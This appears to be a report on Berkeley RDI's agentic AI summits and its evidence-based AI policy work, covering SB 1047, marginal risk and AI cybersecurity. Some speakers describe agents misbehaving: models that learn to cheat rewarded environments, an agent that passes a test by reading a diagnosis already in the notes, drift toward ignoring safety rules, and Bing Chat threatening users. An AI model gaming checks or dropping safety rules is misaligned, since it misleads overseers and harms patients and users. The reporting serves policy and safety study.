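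Some sponsors set their own tasks. Lambda's track pitted attacking agents against defending ones. Meta's PyTorch team, Hugging Face and the startup Unsloth asked for training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model learns by trial and error. Jerry Tworek, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, warned at the 2026 summit that a model will learn to cheat in any environment that rewards cheating, and will then cheat in the real world too. *You cannot send an AI agent to jail* (Sadki, 2026), an attendee's account, quotes the warning.

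There is some evidence that people used the entries afterwards. NAAMSE is now an online tool that companies can try on their own agents, and it has a leaderboard of well-known models. PolyU's team released EvoGit's code. Castelino and Dalmia hoped for a paper and perhaps a patent. Several major AI developers have reported their models' scores on CyberGym, but there is no sign yet that any has done so for a test invented for the competition.

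### The Agentic AI Summit

The first Agentic AI Summit took place at Berkeley on August 2, 2025, and drew over 2,000 people in person. The center now puts the online audience at more than 40,000. Its initial estimate was more than 30,000, in a thank-you email sent four days after the event that Karp (2025) forwarded to a discussion group in *Fwd*. The later figure may include people who watched the recordings.

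The second summit, on August 1 and 2, 2026, was more than twice as large. Berkeley RDI reported about 5,000 people in person, 100,000 viewers online and 200 speakers on four stages, but didn't say how long someone had to watch to count as a viewer. According to Sadki, the attendees came from more than 1,500 companies and 250 universities.

At the 2025 summit, Song argued that agents must be tested for safety before they are used and should have only the permissions they need, according to *From Demos to Deployment* (2025), a set of notes on the talks. A year later, after the Hugging Face break-in, she said the systems researchers use for testing had become a target.

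Several speakers in 2026 worried about more ordinary failures. Vanguard's head of AI research pointed out that an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has less than a 60% chance of getting ten steps right in a row (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.599). This assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake, and good agents sometimes do. But Jialiang Wan of Postman, which makes software for connecting programs, described a similar drop in tests. Most models scored 88% to 97% on single tasks and 44% to 73% on long chains of them.

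An agent can also get the right answer in the wrong way. Emily Zhu of Scale AI described one that was supposed to detect kidney failure from laboratory results but instead looked up the diagnosis a doctor had already written in the patient's notes. It would have passed a test that checked only the final answer, but it would be no help with a patient who hadn't been diagnosed yet.

Hao Sun of Ohio State University described how an agent that keeps learning as it works could become less safe without any attacker. If the agent ignores a safety rule while completing a task, and the feedback rewards only the completed task, the next update makes the agent more likely to ignore the rule again.

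Neil Lawrence, a chief scientist and company co-founder, asked who answers for such mistakes. He argued that society holds people to account through punishment, embarrassment and job loss, none of which works on a computer. He also thought it "absolutely disastrous" to make employees sign off on a system they have never seen and do not understand.

Most of the program was about building and selling agents. The most popular speakers in the center's survey included Andrew Ng, who predicted that there would be no "AI job apocalypse," and Peter DeSantis of Amazon, who spoke about computing infrastructure. The center listed the ten sessions and topics that interested attendees most, with robotics first and AI safety last, though the list may not be in order of popularity. Sun said he seemed to be the only academic in the safety session.

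## What does it want from AI policy, and has it had any effect?

Song and her co-authors want AI rules to be based on scientific evidence, and they want some rules whose main purpose is to produce that evidence. This view is called evidence-based AI policy. Most of the center's part in it is Song's own work, since she signs policy papers in a personal capacity with researchers from other universities. The clearest sign of influence is a 2025 report to California's governor, on which she was one of five senior advisors.

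### The 2024 proposal

Song and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) on September 24, 2024. Rishi Bommasani, Daniel Ho, Dan Jurafsky, Sanmi Koyejo, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang were at Stanford, Sanjeev Arora and Arvind Narayanan were at Princeton, and Ion Stoica was at Berkeley. Yejin Choi, Hima Lakkaraju, Alondra Nelson, Emma Pierson, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux and Suresh Venkatasubramanian came from seven other institutions.

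California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was then deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most expensive AI models. Researchers disagreed about which risks mattered most, whether and when they would appear, and who should deal with them. The proposal took no explicit side on the bill, but it said the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy." Newsom vetoed the bill five days later and wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science," though the similar wording doesn't show that he had read the proposal.

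*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US agencies, distinguishes two roles for experts. Issue advocates use evidence to narrow the options to the policy they prefer, while honest brokers use it to widen the options. The 2024 authors presented themselves as something like brokers between people who want strong regulation and people who want none. But a call for a high standard of proof, made days before a veto decision, was bound to help the bill's opponents.

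The proposal has five recommendations. The examples below are partly the authors' and partly illustrations.

- Study the risks, from scams and discrimination to biological weapons. A government could fund a trial of whether novices plan a dangerous experiment better with a chatbot than with a search engine.
- Make AI development more transparent. Developers might have to report a model's size, its test results and any theft of the model, and a registry could list the most capable models.
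- Set up early warning, with tests in the laboratory and reports of harm after release. A hospital that suffered an AI-assisted attack would know where to report it.
- Develop defenses, including safer kinds of AI and better protection against misuse. Stronger security on ordinary computer systems would limit the damage from AI-assisted break-ins.
- Reduce the divisions among researchers. Computer scientists, lawyers and company representatives who disagree about AI risk could work on joint projects and meet regularly.

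The authors also wanted a blueprint specifying in advance which events should trigger which policies. For example, experts might agree that if a model can break into a fully updated web browser, defenders must get the model a month before the public does. People could accept that rule whether they expect such a model next year or in 20 years. Benchmarks such as the center's ExploitGym could help show when the condition has been met.

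A month later, Song (2024) gave a talk titled *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future* at an event of the AI safety organization FAR.AI. She counted about 120 AI bills in Congress and 600 in the states, and warned that ad hoc regulation could do harm. But she also said voluntary disclosure by developers was not enough and called for regulation to standardize it.

### Marginal risk

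Marginal risk is the expected harm that an AI system adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

One example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025), which Song co-wrote, reports that studies up to mid-2024 found AI-written phishing less effective than phishing written by humans. Later research found that fully automated phishing could match human experts. If an expert writes 20 emails a day and one in ten works, there are two victims. A model that is just as persuasive and writes 2,000 emails a day would have 200. The marginal risk is the additional 198 victims a day, all due to volume, so a sensible remedy would be to limit bulk email or make stolen passwords less useful. If criminals could already send 2,000 equally good emails with older software,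 the model would add no risk.

Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline. If researchers compare each new model only with the one before it, they can miss a large risk that builds up through a series of small increases. Opponents of regulation have also used the concept. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks.

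### Can a demand for evidence delay needed rules?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote Casado and the 2024 proposal as examples of a wider movement that worries them. They argue that governments that wait for strong evidence may neglect serious risks and make the evidence harder to get.

One reason is that companies hold much of the evidence. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft worked on the problem but never published a report on the cause. Other harms are hard to measure or have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine successful flights before it exploded on its tenth.

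Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also used calls for more research to postpone regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, came to see a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay."

Casper and colleagues found that five of the 2024 proposal's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Pineau, for instance, was Meta's vice president of AI research. Song was not one of the five, although she had founded a blockchain company, Oasis Labs. A note later appeared on the proposal's website saying that several authors had other affiliations, without naming them. A legislator reading the proposal during the fight over SB 1047 would have wanted to know about these ties, although they don't make its argument wrong.

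The critics distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, for example, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. The critics accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce information. Casper and colleagues list 15 such process measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. In February 2025 they counted nine fully in place in the European Union and one each in the United States and Britain.

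### The 2025 reply

All 17 people who wrote the 2024 proposal, along with three new colleagues, published a longer article in *Science* on July 31, 2025. The article left out the sentence about a high evidentiary standard. It cited the critics, gave the same warning about tobacco and fossil fuel companies, and disclosed the authors' business interests, including Song's role at Virtue AI. In *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lead author Bommasani said the aim was to avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence."

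Most of the article is about policies that would produce evidence. It recommends that governments encourage developers to test models before release and to let outsiders test them too. The testers would publish who paid, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to report bad results. Large developers would tell the public, as well as governments, how they manage risks. After release, governments would collect reports of harm, as the US cybersecurity agency does for cyberattacks.

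The article also calls for a safe harbor, which would legally protect outside researchers who follow set rules and report flaws responsibly. To find out whether a model can help a criminal, a researcher often has to get around its safeguards. That usually breaks the company's terms of service, so the researcher risks losing access or being sued.

The two sides mostly agree on near-term policy. Both support disclosure, outside testing and incident reports, and both accept that a strict limit on AI needs more justification than a reporting duty. They were probably never far apart, since Casper and colleagues thank Song and Bommasani for discussions. But neither side says how much evidence would justify a substantive rule, which is the hardest question if the feared harm is unprecedented and irreversible.

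They also disagree about the thresholds in some laws, which apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The 2024 proposal objected that no solid evidence supports these thresholds. Casper and colleagues reply that a badly chosen threshold for a process rule only creates unnecessary paperwork for some companies.

The opposite worry is that early rules would burden open research. A university group that lets anyone download its model could hardly meet a requirement to monitor the copies, and it may have no lawyers to file the reports. The 2024 proposal partly reflected this concern and called for research on how much disclosure justifies the burden. Casper and colleagues answer that the paperwork is light and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised much of it. This is a good answer for those companies but a weak one for a university.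 Lawmakers could exempt small groups, but they would then need a threshold for what counts as small.

### Will AI help attackers or defenders?

Song and her colleagues applied the marginal-risk approach most fully to cybersecurity. Guo and colleagues divided a cyberattack into seven steps and rated AI's effect on each, from none to large-scale use in the real world. They did the same for defense. In April 2025, AI was already helping criminals deceive people on a large scale. In one case, thieves in Hong Kong faked a company's finance chief on a video call and stole $25 million. Most AI attacks on software, however, still existed only in research.

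The paper predicted that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term, for several reasons:

- Many defensive tools also work for attack. A program that finds flaws so that their owner can fix them will find them for a thief as well.
- Attackers can afford mistakes. A failed attack costs little and one success is enough, while a defender who misses one attack may lose everything.
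- Repairs are slow. Hospitals take an average of 471 days to install a fix, and attackers can study the published fix to learn where the flaw is.
- The two sides may find different flaws, so a defender who finds and fixes many could still miss the one an attacker uses.

The authors thought the advantage could move to defenders in the long run, as AI finds and repairs flaws faster and helps prove programs secure. They recommended better benchmarks, more security tests before release, more transparency and early access for defenders to new models. They also noted that no benchmark was dedicated to writing exploits, a gap that ExploitGym filled a year later.

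Some evidence on early access now comes from Project Glasswing, which gave a few large US technology firms Claude Mythos Preview before others could use it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change. The share fell mainly because defenders found many more flaws first.

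The result supports the recommendation but doesn't refute the forecast, because defenders had a head start they would not normally get. However, giving a few American firms a head start leaves everyone else behind, which fits poorly with the center's goal of making AI accessible to all.

### The meetings

The 2024 proposal called for a series of meetings to work toward its blueprint. Song led a 45-minute discussion group on the afternoon of her FAR.AI talk, but no published result from it is known. She also presented the proposal at the ATxSummit, a technology conference in Singapore, and in the center's course that December, in a lecture called *Towards Building Safe & Trustworthy AI Agents* (2024).

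Of the meetings, the Singapore Conference on AI had the most substantial output. Singapore's government hosted it on April 26, 2025, and Song sat on its eight-member planning committee with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out priorities for AI safety research that came from the conference. Casper helped coordinate the writing, which is another sign that the two camps can work together.

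The center hosted an online workshop on November 6 and 12, 2025, advertised in its *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*. The first day's speakers included Song, security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. The workshop focused more on assessing AI threats and defenses than on law, and the center announced no report or recommendations from it.

A workshop closer to the proposal's theme took place at Berkeley on April 30, 2026, but the center did not organize it. According to the Funcheap event listing *AI Governance Workshop* (2026), the Simons Institute and a technology policy program at CITRIS, another Berkeley institute, hosted it. State senator Jerry McNerney and Venkatasubramanian, one of Song's co-authors, gave the main talks on how to make rules evidence-based and adaptable.

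None of these meetings appears to have produced the blueprint. In October 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* proposed that a large AI research conference take on building agreement, which suggests that nobody was yet doing it well.

### Influence on law

Newsom commissioned a report on AI in September 2024, the month of his veto. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on June 17, 2025. The project's three leaders, its two lead writers and three of its senior advisors, including Song, also co-wrote the *Science* article that appeared six weeks later. The two documents share many ideas because they share many authors, and it is hard to say which influenced the other.

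The report recommends protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, public disclosure, and a system for reporting harm. It calls thresholds imperfect but necessary. It also counts simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, so a government need not wait for people to get hurt before acting. This is closer to the critics' position than the 2024 proposal was. Like the proposal, the report neither supports nor opposes any particular bill.

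In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. According to California Compute, an unofficial website, the report informed the law's final provisions, including a plan for a public computing consortium. The overlap in content makes this plausible. It is unknown how much Song contributed to the report, which lists her under the university rather than the center.

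In Stanford HAI's *Fostering Effective Policy for a Brave New AI World* (2025), Bommasani said that earlier work on marginal risk informed a federal government report on openly available models, and that the approach continued under President Trump. He helped run a private workshop with White House officials as part of that effort. The report came out before the September 2024 proposal, so the proposal cannot have influenced it. Bommasani did not mention Song or the center.
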